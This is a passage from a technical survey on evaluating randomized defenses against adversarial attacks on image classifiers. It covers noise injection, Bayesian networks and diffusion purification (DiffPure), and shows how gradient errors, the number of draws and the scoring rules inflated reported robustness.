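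Dhillon and colleagues tested the defense on CIFAR-10, mostly with the single-step FGSM attack averaged over 100 draws. Athalye and colleagues wrote that these were the only tests, but Dhillon and colleagues also ran an iterative attack with 10 draws per step. It took only four steps at a budget of 4/255 and left the pruned network with 76.7% accuracy. Images made by attacking the original, unpruned network reduced the pruned network's accuracy to 50.8%, about 26 points lower. Dhillon and colleagues attributed this gap to noisier gradients, so the 76.7% largely reflects a weak attack.

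They also tried adding Gaussian noise to the weights or activations of the same network, but this gave no robustness. They did not explain why pruning worked when other noise did not. The table suggests this may be because noise added to an activation hindered the attack much less than pruning did, since it does not multiply the gradient passing through the activation.

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues attacked pruning by averaging gradients over 10 random draws per step. They also fixed exploding gradients caused by division by numbers very close to 0. Accuracy fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031. When they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all 10 tries, accuracy at 0.031 was still below 10%.

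The number of draws cannot explain the difference from the earlier result. Dhillon and colleagues also used 10 draws per step, at almost the same budget (4/255 is about 0.016), and their attack left accuracy at 76.7%. The 2018 attack ran for hundreds of steps instead of four and used repaired gradients. It also targeted a different network and the faulty copy of the defense mentioned in the first section, so its exact accuracies may not apply to the original defense.

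### Random self-ensemble

*Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) adds Gaussian noise before every convolutional layer, during both training and inference. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 before the first layer and 0.1 before the others. To classify an image, the defense averages the class probabilities over 50 draws of the noise, although about 10 give nearly the same accuracy.

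The network has to learn to work with the noise. When the team added noise only at test time, accuracy was about 20% even without an attack. Training with noise also changes the weights in a way that could help without any randomness at test time. Write ℓ(ε) for the loss with noise ε. For small noise with variance σ² in each coordinate, a second-order expansion gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(\varepsilon)] \approx \ell(0)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla^2_\varepsilon \ell(0)\big)$$

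The linear term vanishes because the noise has a mean of zero. The remaining term penalizes curvature, so training favors a smoother loss.

On CIFAR-10, the defense kept 86.1% accuracy under one setting of Carlini and Wagner's attack, compared with 8.9% for an undefended network and 47.9% for the next-best defense. The attack accounted for the noise, but this setting strongly favored small perturbations. The attack minimizes the size of the perturbation plus c times a misclassification loss, and c was only 0.03. At c = 0.2, the defense's accuracy fell to 34.8%.

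### Noise with a learned scale

Parametric noise injection (He, Rakin and Fan, 2019) adds Gaussian noise to the weights or activations and learns the scale of the noise during adversarial training. Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learn2Perturb* that noise increases the training loss, so training tends to push the scale toward zero.

Their own defense, Learn2Perturb, adds noise θ·N(0, 1) to the network's features, with a separate scale θ for each feature. Training alternates between two updates:

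1. Hold the noise scales fixed and update the weights to reduce the classification loss.
2. Hold the weights fixed and update the scales to reduce the classification loss minus a reward proportional to √θ.

The reward encourages more noise but fades as training continues, and a minimum value keeps each scale from reaching zero. The network trains on an equal mix of clean and attacked images.

Jeddi and colleagues tested the defenses on CIFAR-10 using seven-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, then repeated the attack with 80 draws per step. The one-draw results below are for their largest network. They do not specify the network for the 80-draw test, so comparing the columns assumes it was the same one.

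| Defense | One draw per step | 80 draws per step |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training without noise | 43.9% | – |
| Parametric noise injection | 49.4% | 48.65% |
| Adv-BNN | 53.6% | 51.19% |
| Learn2Perturb | 56.1% | 53.34% |

Averaging removed less than three points, and Learn2Perturb stayed 9.4 points ahead of adversarial training without noise. This is the best evidence here that noise helps, but the attack used very few steps. With a step size of 0.01, a pixel that starts at the wrong bound needs all seven steps to reach the right one. The attack by Eustratiadis and colleagues, which also averaged over nearby images, left parametric noise injection with 34.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ten steps. Their setup may have differed, but the result suggests that 80 draws alone did not make the attack as strong as possible.

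Some of the published one-draw results are also doubtful. For three smaller networks, Jeddi and colleagues list the same accuracy, 54.62% ± 0.06, for Adv-BNN and Learn2Perturb. This is probably a copying error. For one of these networks, the listed figure would make Adv-BNN more accurate under PGD than under single-step FGSM, which is normally the weaker attack.

Tests with Carlini and Wagner's attack show why the early results for random self-ensemble are hard to trust. When the attack's κ setting is above 0, the attack continues past the decision boundary until the wrong class leads by that margin, so noise is less likely to undo it. Raising κ from 0 to 5 reduced Learn2Perturb's accuracy from 83.6% to 34.8%, and that of parametric noise injection from 66.9% to 0.8%.

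### Adv-BNN and its re-evaluation

Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, combine adversarial training with a Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Each time the network runs, it samples every weight as

$$w=\mu+e^{s}\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim N(0,1)$$

Training adjusts μ and s to classify attacked images correctly, with a penalty for moving far from a fixed Gaussian distribution. The prediction averages the class probabilities over 10 to 20 draws of the weights.

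At a budget of 0.035, Adv-BNN kept 45.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 31.1% for ordinary adversarial training. On STL-10, a dataset of larger images, the figures were 37.6% and 27.4%. Random weights without adversarial training gave no robustness.

The attack sampled the weights once per step. Liu, Li and colleagues argued that the noise would cancel over many steps, and found that accuracy barely changed when they increased the number of steps from 20 to 1,000. But a noisy attack with a fixed step size can level off well before it reaches the best perturbation (see the section on gradient variance).

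*Comment on Adv-BNN* (Zimmermann, 2019) repeated the STL-10 test with 150 steps and averaged the gradient over several draws at each step. It also tuned the ordinary adversarial training to make a stronger baseline.

| Network and attack | Budget 0.035 | Budget 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-BNN, one draw per step | 37.6% | 21.1% |
| Adv-BNN, averaged gradients | 30.3% | 8.6% |
| Adversarial training, original baseline | 27.4% | 7.0% |
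| Adversarial training, tuned baseline | 30.6% | 10.8% |

At the smaller budget, Adv-BNN originally led by 10.2 points. Averaging reduced that lead by 7.3 points and the better baseline reduced it by another 3.2, which left Adv-BNN slightly behind. More steps did not strengthen the one-draw attack, so averaging within each step mattered here, at least at the step size used. Zimmermann does not report the number of draws, and more draws might have lowered accuracy further.

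The tuned baseline scored 53.9% on clean images, compared with 59.9% for Adv-BNN. Adv-BNN therefore offered a better balance between clean accuracy and robustness at the smaller budget, even though it was no more robust. Zimmermann also retrained Adv-BNN using averaged attacks. The retrained network kept 31.2% and 13.4% accuracy at the two budgets, slightly more than the tuned baseline, but Zimmermann thought the choice of training settings might explain the difference.

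### The same network with and without noise

*Improving the Behaviour of Vision Transformers with Token-consistent Stochastic Layers* provides a later, cleaner comparison for parametric noise injection. All versions start from the same pretrained ImageNet model and get the same kind of adversarial training. Some use parametric noise injection, and others use the paper's own method, which multiplies features inside the network by random numbers between 1 − Δ and 1 + Δ. The table shows accuracy under 10-step PGD with five restarts and a budget of 2/255. The noisy networks average 50 draws for each prediction.

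| Noise | No attack | One draw per step | Five draws per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 42.3% | 42.3% |
| Parametric noise injection | 73.8% | 45.2% | 40.9% |
| Random factors, Δ = 0.1 | 71.8% | 42.9% | 42.5% |
| Random factors, Δ = 0.5 | 73.7% | 46.2% | 41.6% |
| Random factors, Δ = 1 | 73.8% | 49.3% | 39.6% |

The networks with more noise look more robust under the one-draw attack, but the network with the most noise is the least robust under the five-draw attack. The five-draw attack computed five times as many gradients, and the network without noise might also have lost some accuracy if the attacker had used the extra gradients to take more steps. Even so, the noise gave little or no robustness beyond what adversarial training provided, though it raised accuracy on clean images by about two points in most cases.

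The paper notes that averaging makes the attack require more computation, but five draws per step is few, and a determined attacker could use many more.

Another way to isolate the effect of the noise is to turn it off after training. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* describes a defense that adds noise only near the end of the network. An encoder turns the image into a mean and a spread for each of 512 features. The defense samples the features 100 times, classifies each sample and takes a majority vote. Against six attacks on CIFAR-10, the network kept 50.6% accuracy without sampling and 51.0% with it. The best noise-free training method in the comparison kept 49.8%. On CIFAR-100, sampling did not change robust accuracy. Sampling lowered clean accuracy by 2.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.4 on CIFAR-100.

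The defense can also use disagreement among its samples to refuse uncertain images. With refusals allowed, it correctly classified 56.2% of the CIFAR-10 images it accepted under attack, compared with 53.0% for the best noise-free method. The noise may therefore be more useful for detecting uncertain answers than for making answers more robust.

For *DIGN*, a noise-based defense from 2026, turning off the noise made a much larger difference (see the section on convergence), but a weak attack probably explains at least part of that difference.

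### Noisier gradients and smaller gradients

Noise can weaken an attack in two ways without making the classifier more robust. It can increase the variance of the gradient, as activation pruning does, or it can shrink the mean gradient, which happens when gradients from different draws point in opposite directions and partly cancel. The number of draws needed to get the sign of a pixel's derivative right with a given probability is proportional to (σ/μ)², where μ is the mean derivative and σ its standard deviation. Halving μ or doubling σ therefore quadruples the number of draws the attacker needs.

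A smaller mean gradient can also be a sign of real robustness. In the linear case of Däubener and Fischer's condition, the shortest perturbation that reduces the margin h to zero has length h/‖∇h‖. If the margin is 2 and the gradient has length 4, the attacker needs a perturbation of length 0.5. If noise halves both, the required length stays the same, but finding the right direction takes four times as many draws if the variance is unchanged. If noise halves only the gradient, the required length doubles to 1 and the classifier is more robust. An evaluator who measures only the gradient cannot tell these cases apart.

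Shrinking every gradient by the same factor doesn't change PGD's signed steps, but an attack that adds raw gradients to the image will take smaller steps and may need a larger step size.

### What it means when EOT is no stronger than PGD

On CIFAR-10, feature-level smoothing kept 54.0% accuracy under 100-step PGD, 54.4% under EOT with 10 draws, and 54.6% under EOT with 50 or 100. Because EOT was no stronger than PGD, the defense's designers concluded that its gradients were reliable.

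If EOT had been clearly stronger, it would have shown that the one-draw attack was too weak. The opposite result is harder to interpret, because it can arise for several reasons:

- The gradients from different draws may already agree, in which case the conclusion is correct.
- PGD may already average out unreliable gradients over its many steps.
- Both attacks may still be too noisy. If μ/σ is 0.01, going from one draw to 10 lowers the chance of a wrong-way step only from 49.6% to 48.7%.
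- Every gradient may contain an error that averaging cannot remove, as probably happened with the point-cloud defense that shuffles its input.
- The attack may be maximizing an unsuitable loss, so that better gradients do not help.

For feature-level smoothing, the gradients probably agree across noise draws, because the noise enters just before the final layer and most of the network is the same in every draw. Turning the noise off changed robust accuracy by only 0.4 points, which also supports this.

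But reliable gradients do not guarantee a strong attack. In another test, PGD reduced accuracy to 54.6% after 100 steps, and neither 1,000 steps nor 10 restarts changed this by more than 0.1 points. The six attacks together, several of which used other losses, lowered it to 51.0%. The different losses probably account for most of this drop, since the best noise-free network's accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 53.9% to 49.8%. Part of the drop could also come from giving a random classifier more chances to fail.

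## Diffusion purification: why its reported robustness fell

Diffusion purification adds random noise to an image, removes the noise with a generative model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known version, DiffPure, and reported 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Later evaluations of the same defense found about 46%, and one reported 17%.

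The original figure depends on three assumptions: the attack had correct gradients, it averaged enough draws, and the scoring rule suited the way people would use the defense. Correcting the gradients accounts for most of the fall to 46%, while extra draws made almost no difference. The further fall to 17% came mostly from a stricter scoring rule.

### How DiffPure cleans an image

A diffusion model is a neural network that has learned to remove noise from images. DiffPure first adds noise to the input x:

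$$u_n=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$$

Here ε is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and α sets how much of the original image remains. DiffPure then removes the noise in n small steps. Each step runs the network once and adds a little fresh noise, so one draw consists of the initial noise and the noise added at each step. For CIFAR-10, n is 100 and α is about 0.90.

There must be enough noise to disrupt the perturbation, but not so much that it destroys the object in the picture. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean ones. They also proved an upper limit on the distance between the purified image and the clean original. But Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, point out that this limit is larger than the perturbation itself, so it does not guarantee that purification removes any of the perturbation.

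A rough calculation shows why a perturbation can survive the noise. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values to between −1 and 1, where a budget of 8/255 allows changes of up to 0.063. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times as much, so it hides the change to any one value. But if the attacker changes all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by the full budget, the perturbation has a length of 0.063 × √3,072, or about 3.5, while the noise in any single direction has a standard deviation of 0.32. Along the direction of the perturbation, the noisy attacked image is about ten standard deviations from where the noisy clean image would be. The noise doesn't erase the perturbation's pattern, so the defense depends on how the diffusion model responds to that pattern.

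Kassis and colleagues argue that attackers can exploit this response, because the diffusion model is itself a neural network vulnerable to small input changes. The model's weights never change, although their theorem describes the attacker as optimizing them. The proof amounts to the EOT identity from the first section. It shows that an attacker can target the purifier's output, but not how often the attack will succeed.

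### Why exact gradients need so much memory

Write one denoising step as u_{i−1} = F_i(u_i), so that u_0 is the purified image. If g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to u_i, the chain rule gives

$$g_i=\Big(\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial u_i}\Big)^{\!\top} g_{i-1}$$

The attacker starts from the classifier's gradient g_0 and works back to g_n. Each step needs the diffusion network's internal values from the matching denoising step. The usual method stores them all, so memory grows in proportion to the number of steps. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit 20 steps on a graphics card with 40 GB of memory. At that rate, DiffPure's 100 steps would need about 200 GB.

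Researchers have used three ways around this limit:

- The adjoint method treats denoising as a continuous process and solves a second equation backward in time to get the gradient. It recomputes the images along the way instead of storing them, so memory use stays constant however many steps there are.
- A surrogate process is a shortened purifier that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker computes gradients through the short version and tests the attacked image on the real one.
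- Checkpointing stores only the image after each step. On the way back, it reruns one step at a time to recover the network's internal values. For CIFAR-10, the 100 stored images contain only about 300,000 numbers in total. The price is one extra forward pass, and the gradient is exact as long as each rerun matches the original.

Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which is exact in theory but relies on a numerical solver to recompute the intermediate images in reverse order. Suppose there is no noise and a forward step of size h takes u to u′ = u + h·f(u). The backward step estimates u as u′ − h·f(u′), which is off by about h²f′(u)f(u), and these errors build up. If f(u) = au and each forward step increases u by 10%, each backward step reduces it by 10%, so after 100 steps in each direction the method recovers (1.1 × 0.9)¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of the starting value. With 100 steps of 1%, it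 recovers 99%. When the recomputed images are wrong, the attacker evaluates the network's derivatives at the wrong points.

Nie and colleagues checked the method on a problem with a known answer, one-dimensional Gaussian data, and found that the gradient error shrank as the steps got smaller. But for Gaussian data, the denoising function is linear, so its slope is the same at every point. Evaluating the slope at the wrong point still gives the right value, so the check could not have revealed this kind of error.

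### The effect of better gradients

Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure on 512 CIFAR-10 images, computing gradients with either the adjoint method or a 20-step surrogate. Both attacks used 200 PGD steps with 20 draws per step. DiffPure kept 74.4% accuracy under the adjoint attack and 46.8% under the surrogate attack. Only the gradient method differed, so it explains the drop in accuracy.

They also ran AutoAttack with the surrogate. Together with the original result from Nie and colleagues, that gives four combinations, all with the same type of classifier and 20 draws per step:

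| Attack | Adjoint gradients | Surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 70.6% | 63.6% |
| PGD | 74.4% | 46.8% |

The fall from 70.6% to 46.8% can't be divided uniquely between the better gradient and the change of attack, because the effect of each depends on which is changed first. Changing the gradient first lowers accuracy by 7.0 points, and switching to PGD then lowers it by another 16.8. In the other order, switching to PGD raises accuracy by 3.7 points, and the better gradient then lowers it by 27.5. PGD was the stronger attack only with the better gradient. It also had twice as many steps as AutoAttack, which may explain part of its advantage.

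A cleaner comparison used a purifier that adds no noise during denoising and takes only ten steps, few enough for ordinary backpropagation. Accuracy under attack was 70.5% with adjoint gradients and 36.0% with exact ones, so the attack with adjoint gradients missed more than half of the defense's failures.

The surrogate also biases the gradient, and the bias grows as the attacker uses fewer surrogate steps. With 20 draws per attack step, DiffPure's accuracy was 46.8% against a 20-step surrogate, 50.1% against a 10-step one and 62.9% against a 4-step one. Averaging more draws could not remove this bias, because every draw would use the same inaccurate surrogate.

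Li and colleagues used checkpointing to attack DiffPure with exact gradients, again with 200 PGD steps and 20 draws, but with a larger classifier than in the comparisons above. With this classifier, DiffPure's accuracy was 71.3% in the original evaluation, 51.1% under Lee and Kim's surrogate attack, and 45.8% under the exact-gradient attack. Du and colleagues later measured 45.7% with their own exact-gradient attack, which suggests that neither team had made a serious coding error.

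The 5.3-point gap between the results with surrogate and exact gradients is less certain than the earlier drop because it comes from two separate papers. If the papers used different samples of 512 images, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about six points.

### Whether 20 draws were enough

Nie and colleagues tested different numbers of draws and found that accuracy at this budget stopped falling at five. They used 20 to be safe. Accuracy did level off, but about 25 points too high, because averaging can't correct the adjoint method's errors.

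Two other checks were equally misleading. Nie and colleagues found that making the denoising steps ten times smaller barely changed accuracy, and took this as a sign that the solver was accurate enough. They also found that the gradient-free Square attack left 85.4% accuracy, well above the 70.6% from the gradient-based attack, and concluded that the defense was not just hiding its gradients. But gradient-free attacks often fail on randomized classifiers (see the section on convergence), so this comparison could not show that the gradients were good.

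Testing the number of draws is more informative when the gradients are exact. In the evaluation by Li and colleagues, doubling the draws from 20 to 40 changed accuracy from 45.8% to 45.6%. Doubling the steps from 200 to 400 changed it to 46.2%. They ran each attack three times on 512 images, so these changes amount to about three and five of 1,536 classifications. There is no sign that 20 draws were too few, although doubling the draws is a weak test when gradients are very noisy.

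Kassis and colleagues recommend at least 64 draws when accuracy is critical. For one CIFAR-10 image, they estimated the gradient 20 times at each number of draws and measured how much the estimates differed. The differences shrank until about 64 draws and then seemed to level off. However, the σ/√m rule predicts this pattern for any defense. Going from 10 draws to 64 cuts the noise by a factor of 2.5, while going from 64 to 128 cuts it by only a further factor of 1.4. The flattening therefore doesn't show where the gradient becomes accurate. To find that point, they would have had to compare the noise with the length of the average gradient.

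Their software computes up to 128 draws in parallel, and they used it for an attack with 128 draws but only 10 steps. DiffPure kept 48.0% accuracy with the smaller classifier, about the same as under Lee and Kim's attack with 20 draws and 200 steps. The extra draws may have made up for the smaller number of steps. An attack with 128 draws and 200 steps would run the diffusion network 2.56 million times per image, compared with 400,000 for Li and colleagues' attack.

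### When exact gradients are not exact

Checkpointing gives the right gradient only if the code reruns each step correctly. Kassis and colleagues report problems in every earlier implementation for diffusion purification. One involves torchsde, a common library for solving the equations behind diffusion models. It stores the time of each denoising step in one number format, so code that reruns the step in another format gets slightly different times.

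They measured the effect on one CIFAR-10 image. At DiffPure's normal setting, the difference between the faulty and corrected gradients was as long as the corrected gradient itself, a relative error of 100%. This error doesn't show that the two gradients are nearly orthogonal, as they describe them. If the gradients were equally long, they would be 60 degrees apart, and they could be nearly orthogonal only if the faulty one had almost no length. PGD uses only the gradient's signs, so the number of wrong signs would have been more informative.

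Kassis and colleagues infer from the library's popularity that several earlier attacks had this problem. Li and colleagues used a different denoising procedure with numbered steps, which may have avoided it. Their result of 45.8% is slightly lower than the 48.0% from the corrected software, so their attack probably had no serious gradient error.

Another problem concerns guided purifiers, which use the original input x at every denoising step to keep the purified image similar to it. A step then has the form u_{i−1} = F_i(u_i, x), and the full gradient is

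$$\nabla_x L=\Big(\frac{\partial u_n}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top} g_n+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top} g_{i-1}$$

The first term tracks the effect of x through the image as it passes through the purifier, and the sum covers the direct effect of x on each step. Basic checkpointing code computes only the first term. The guidance is often itself a gradient, so the terms in the sum require second derivatives, which standard software does not compute unless the programmer enables this.

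For the purifier MimicDiffusion, the missing guidance terms make up the whole gradient. It starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so u_n does not depend on x and the first term is zero. Its reported accuracy under attack was 92.7%. With the guidance terms included, Kassis and colleagues reduced it to 25.8% under a majority vote of 128 draws, and to 2.7% when a single error in 128 draws counted as a failure. If the original attack lacked these terms, its gradient was zero on every draw, so the number of draws cannot explain the original result.

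Kassis and colleagues suggest testing such code by saving every intermediate image from the forward pass and checking that each rerun reproduces it exactly. This would catch the timing error but not missing guidance terms, since the images can match even when the gradient leaves out one of the paths from x.

### How much the corrected code lowered accuracy

The fairest test of the corrections repeats the evaluation from *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, which counts an image as broken if the classifier is wrong on any of 20 draws. Kassis and colleagues kept this rule and used 20 attack steps with 10 draws per step. DiffPure's accuracy fell from 56.3% to 30.9%, and that of GDMP, a guided purifier, fell from 41.0% to 10.6%. If the old and new attacks were otherwise identical, the gradient code caused these drops of 25 and 30 points.

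Kassis and colleagues also present their attack with 128 draws as a test of gradients alone. It left DiffPure with 48.0% accuracy, compared with 62.1% in the earlier evaluation. But the attack used many more draws and fewer steps than earlier work, so this 14-point fall does not isolate the effect of the corrections.

Incorrect gradients also made some new attack methods look better than they were. DiffAttack adds a loss at each denoising step to push the intermediate images away from their normal path. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.9%, almost 24 points below the result for AutoAttack with adjoint gradients, but the two attacks differed in gradient method as well as loss. When Kassis and colleagues gave both attacks exact gradients and scored them by majority vote, each left DiffPure with 39.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with a different classifier, accuracy was 42.2% under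 DiffAttack and 32.8% under the standard attack. The extra losses gave no advantage against DiffPure and may have weakened the attack.

The 46.9% figure may also reflect some lucky misclassifications, since it appears to be the result that Du and colleagues re-scored at 55.5%. DiffHammer, which Wang and colleagues designed for purifiers, also had a coding error that made it combine gradients for large denoising steps with images from small ones.

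### From 46% to 17%

The lowest figure for the standard attack on DiffPure comes from worst-of-ten scoring. Kassis and colleagues compared exact gradients with BPDA in AutoAttack runs of up to 100 steps, with 10 draws per step and the larger classifier.

| Gradients | Majority vote of ten | Worst-of-ten |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 72.3% | 32.8% |
| Exact | 39.5% | 17.2% |

Moving from a majority vote to worst-of-ten scoring lowers accuracy by 39 points for BPDA and 22 points for exact gradients. Even an attack with poor gradients looks powerful under worst-of-ten scoring, partly because the evaluators applied the rule at every step (see the section on scoring). Replacing BPDA with exact gradients lowers accuracy by 33 points under the majority vote but by only 16 under worst-of-ten scoring. Comparisons of gradient methods should therefore avoid a score that lets the weaker method succeed by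 luck.

The exact-gradient result of 39.5% under a vote is fairly close to the 45.8% that Li and colleagues found with single-draw scoring. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, since voting tends to lower accuracy on images that the classifier usually gets wrong. The two figures are not evidence that a much better attack appeared between the two papers. Most of the drop to 17.2% comes from instead measuring whether the defense survives repeated tries.

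Kassis and colleagues list 89.1% accuracy without an attack next to the worst-of-ten results, but this is probably single-draw accuracy. A better baseline is therefore the 76.6% that Wang and colleagues measured on clean images with worst-of-ten scoring.

Wang and colleagues had also tested a standard attack under worst-of-ten scoring, and DiffPure kept 36.9% accuracy. The corrected software lowered this by nearly 20 points. The new evaluation used AutoAttack instead of PGD, so better gradients may explain only part of the drop.

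### An attack with a different perturbation limit

Voting still protected more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images, so Kassis and colleagues designed another attack to defeat it. Ordinary attacks change each pixel almost independently of its neighbors, and they argue that DiffPure's noise easily masks such changes. Their new attack spreads its changes smoothly over neighboring pixels by passing the image through a chain of filters and adjusting the filter weights separately at every pixel.

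The attack also replaces the limit of 8/255 per pixel with a limit on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to a neural network. It minimizes

$$\text{attack loss}+c\cdot\max\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x_{\text{adv}})-0.05,\;0\big)$$

The second term is zero when the images are similar enough, and c sets the penalty when they are not. The attack used 128 draws to estimate the gradient, and DiffPure chose each answer by a vote over 128 draws. DiffPure's accuracy under this attack was 3.1% with the larger classifier and 2.7% with the smaller one. An adversarially trained classifier behind the same purifier did no better, at 0.8%.

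These results show that voting does not protect DiffPure against every change that is hard for people to notice. However, the new attack may change individual pixels by more than 8/255, so its success does not imply that the earlier accuracy of 39.5% at that limit was too high. This also makes it unclear how much of the success comes from the smoothness of the changes and how much from their size.

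### Separating the causes

The next table lists the comparisons that come closest to changing one thing at a time. Their starting points differ because they use different classifiers, attacks and scoring rules.

| What changed | Source | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjoint gradients to 20-step surrogate | Lee and Kim | 74.4% | 46.8% | −27.5 |
| Adjoint to exact gradients, no noise during denoising | Lee and Kim | 70.5% | 36.0% | −34.5 |
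| 20-step surrogate to exact gradients | Lee and Kim; Li and colleagues | 51.1% | 45.8% | −5.3 |
| 20 draws to 40 | Li and colleagues | 45.8% | 45.6% | −0.2 |
| 200 steps to 400 | Li and colleagues | 45.8% | 46.2% | +0.3 |
| Earlier checkpointing code to corrected code | Kassis and colleagues | 56.3% | 30.9% | −25.4 |
| Majority vote of ten to worst-of-ten | Kassis and colleagues | 39.5% | 17.2% | −22.3 |

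The effects of these changes don't simply add up, because more steps do little to strengthen an attack that uses wrong gradients, and a lenient scoring rule can hide the difference between two attacks.

The fall in DiffPure's accuracy from 53.5% to 45.8% is especially hard to explain. Chen and colleagues reported the higher figure in 2023 and Li and colleagues the lower one, and both used checkpointing. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to too few steps or too few draws in the earlier evaluation, but they did not run their own attack with fewer of either, so we can't tell from their results which was responsible. A gradient error in the earlier code could also explain the difference.

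### Design choices that weak attacks had hidden

Weak attacks also led researchers to the wrong conclusions about how to build a purifier. Lee and Kim tested GDMP with two kinds of guidance and with none. The table shows its accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Guidance | No attack | BPDA | Surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| Pixel differences | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| Structural similarity | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

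Under BPDA, guidance seems to raise clean accuracy with almost no loss of robustness. Under the better attack, guidance removes much or most of the remaining robustness. A plausible reason is that guidance keeps the purified image close to the input, which includes the attacker's changes.

Nie and colleagues also reported that DiffPure made adversarially trained classifiers more robust, but Lee and Kim found that purification made one such classifier less robust. They tested a purifier with five denoising steps, for which they could compute direct gradients. Under attack, the classifier kept 69.0% accuracy without purification, 58.2% with this purifier, and 53.0% with a purifier that used more noise.

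Long denoising chains contributed less to robustness than they had seemed to. Li and colleagues tested a version of DiffPure that adds noise only at the start and denoises without further randomness. Its accuracy under attack was 41.2% with 100 denoising steps and 41.4% with one. Clean accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 91.8%. The extra 99 steps had greatly increased the computation needed to attack the defense with exact gradients, but made it hardly more robust against an attacker with enough computing power to do so.

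A defense with a longer chain can still appear more robust if the attacker uses a surrogate. Lee and Kim proposed a purifier that repeats the process eight times with different amounts of noise. It kept 55.8% accuracy, nine points more than DiffPure. But it has 470 denoising steps and the strongest surrogate they tried had seven, while their surrogate for DiffPure had 20 steps in place of 100. Some of the new purifier's advantage may therefore come from a less accurate attack.

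DiffPure no longer compares well with adversarial training at the perturbation limit used in that training. The original evaluation put it about five points ahead of the best network adversarially trained without extra data. In the later comparison by Li and colleagues, adversarially trained networks kept between 64% and 71% accuracy at 8/255, while a five-step DiffPure kept 42.2%. DiffPure did much better under other kinds of perturbation limit. With a limit of 1 on Euclidean length, it kept 60.8%, while the adversarially trained networks kept at most 32.3%. Its remaining advantage is therefore against attacks that the classifier wasn't trained to resist.

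### Evaluations in 2026

Three papers from 2026, which earlier sections described, show how much current practice still varies:

| Evaluation | Gradient through the purifier | Draws and steps |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Exact | 20 draws per step |
| Lin and colleagues | Exact | 2 draws per step for 60 steps |
| *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* | Shortened copy with one or three denoising steps | Comparison of 1, 5 and 10 draws per step |

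The two papers that use exact gradients differ by a factor of ten in the number of draws. But for one purifier that Lin and colleagues tested, a longer attack mattered more than extra draws (see the section on convergence). For the attack that uses a shortened copy, the length of the copy is a more obvious weakness than the number of draws.

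## When the average gradient points the wrong way

An attacker who averages enough unbiased gradients learns which direction raises the average loss fastest. That direction can still be useless if fooling different random draws of the defense takes different perturbations. Averaging over more draws reduces gradient noise, but this conflict between draws remains even when the attacker computes the mean gradient exactly.

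### Two groups of draws that need opposite changes

Suppose the attacker can change a single pixel by r, where r is between −1 and 1. Half of the defense's random draws, group A, misclassify the image only if r is above 0.5. The other half, group B, misclassify it only if r is below −0.5. The attacker can therefore fool half of the draws with a large enough change in either direction, but no single change fools all of them. If the two groups mirror each other, their gradients at r = 0 are equal and opposite, so the average gradient is zero.

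The behavior near zero depends on the loss. Let h be the margin by which the wrong class leads, so a positive h means a misclassification. The description above fits linear margins, with h = 2r − 1 for group A and h = −2r − 1 for group B. It also fits quadratic margins, with h = 1 − 4(r − 1)² for group A and h = 1 − 4(r + 1)² for group B.

| Average over both groups | r = 0 | r = 1 or −1 |
|---|---|---|
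| Share of draws misclassified | 0 | 1/2 |
| Expected margin, straight | −1 | −1 |
| Expected margin, curved | −3 | −7 |
| Expected cross-entropy, straight | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Expected cross-entropy, curved | 0.05 | 0.66 |

Expected cross-entropy is lowest at r = 0, so any nudge sends the attack outward. A random start or a sample with more draws from one group is enough. In the straight version, the expected margin gives the attack no direction. In the curved version, it pulls the attack back to r = 0 from both sides, and more draws only make the attack settle there more precisely.

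The difference comes from how the two objectives weight the draws (see the section on what to average). At r = 0.1 in the curved version, cross-entropy already gives group A 4.6 times the weight of group B, so the attack moves toward one side. The expected margin weights both groups equally, so it favors neither side.

Cross-entropy can also fail once there are two pixels. Suppose the perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) has Euclidean length at most 1. Half of the draws have the margin 2(δ₁ − 0.8), and the other half have 2(δ₂ − 0.8). Changing only one pixel, by 1, fools half of the draws and gives an average cross-entropy of 0.55. Changing both pixels by 0.71 fools none of the draws but gives a higher average of 0.60. An attack that maximizes the average perfectly will therefore change both pixels equally.

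### Randomized ensembles

A randomized ensemble contains a few trained classifiers and picks one at random for each input. An attacker can run every member, so EOT can compute the average gradient exactly instead of sampling. In *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, Perdomo and Singer (2019) warned that an attack on the average of several classifiers could be "arbitrarily ineffective".

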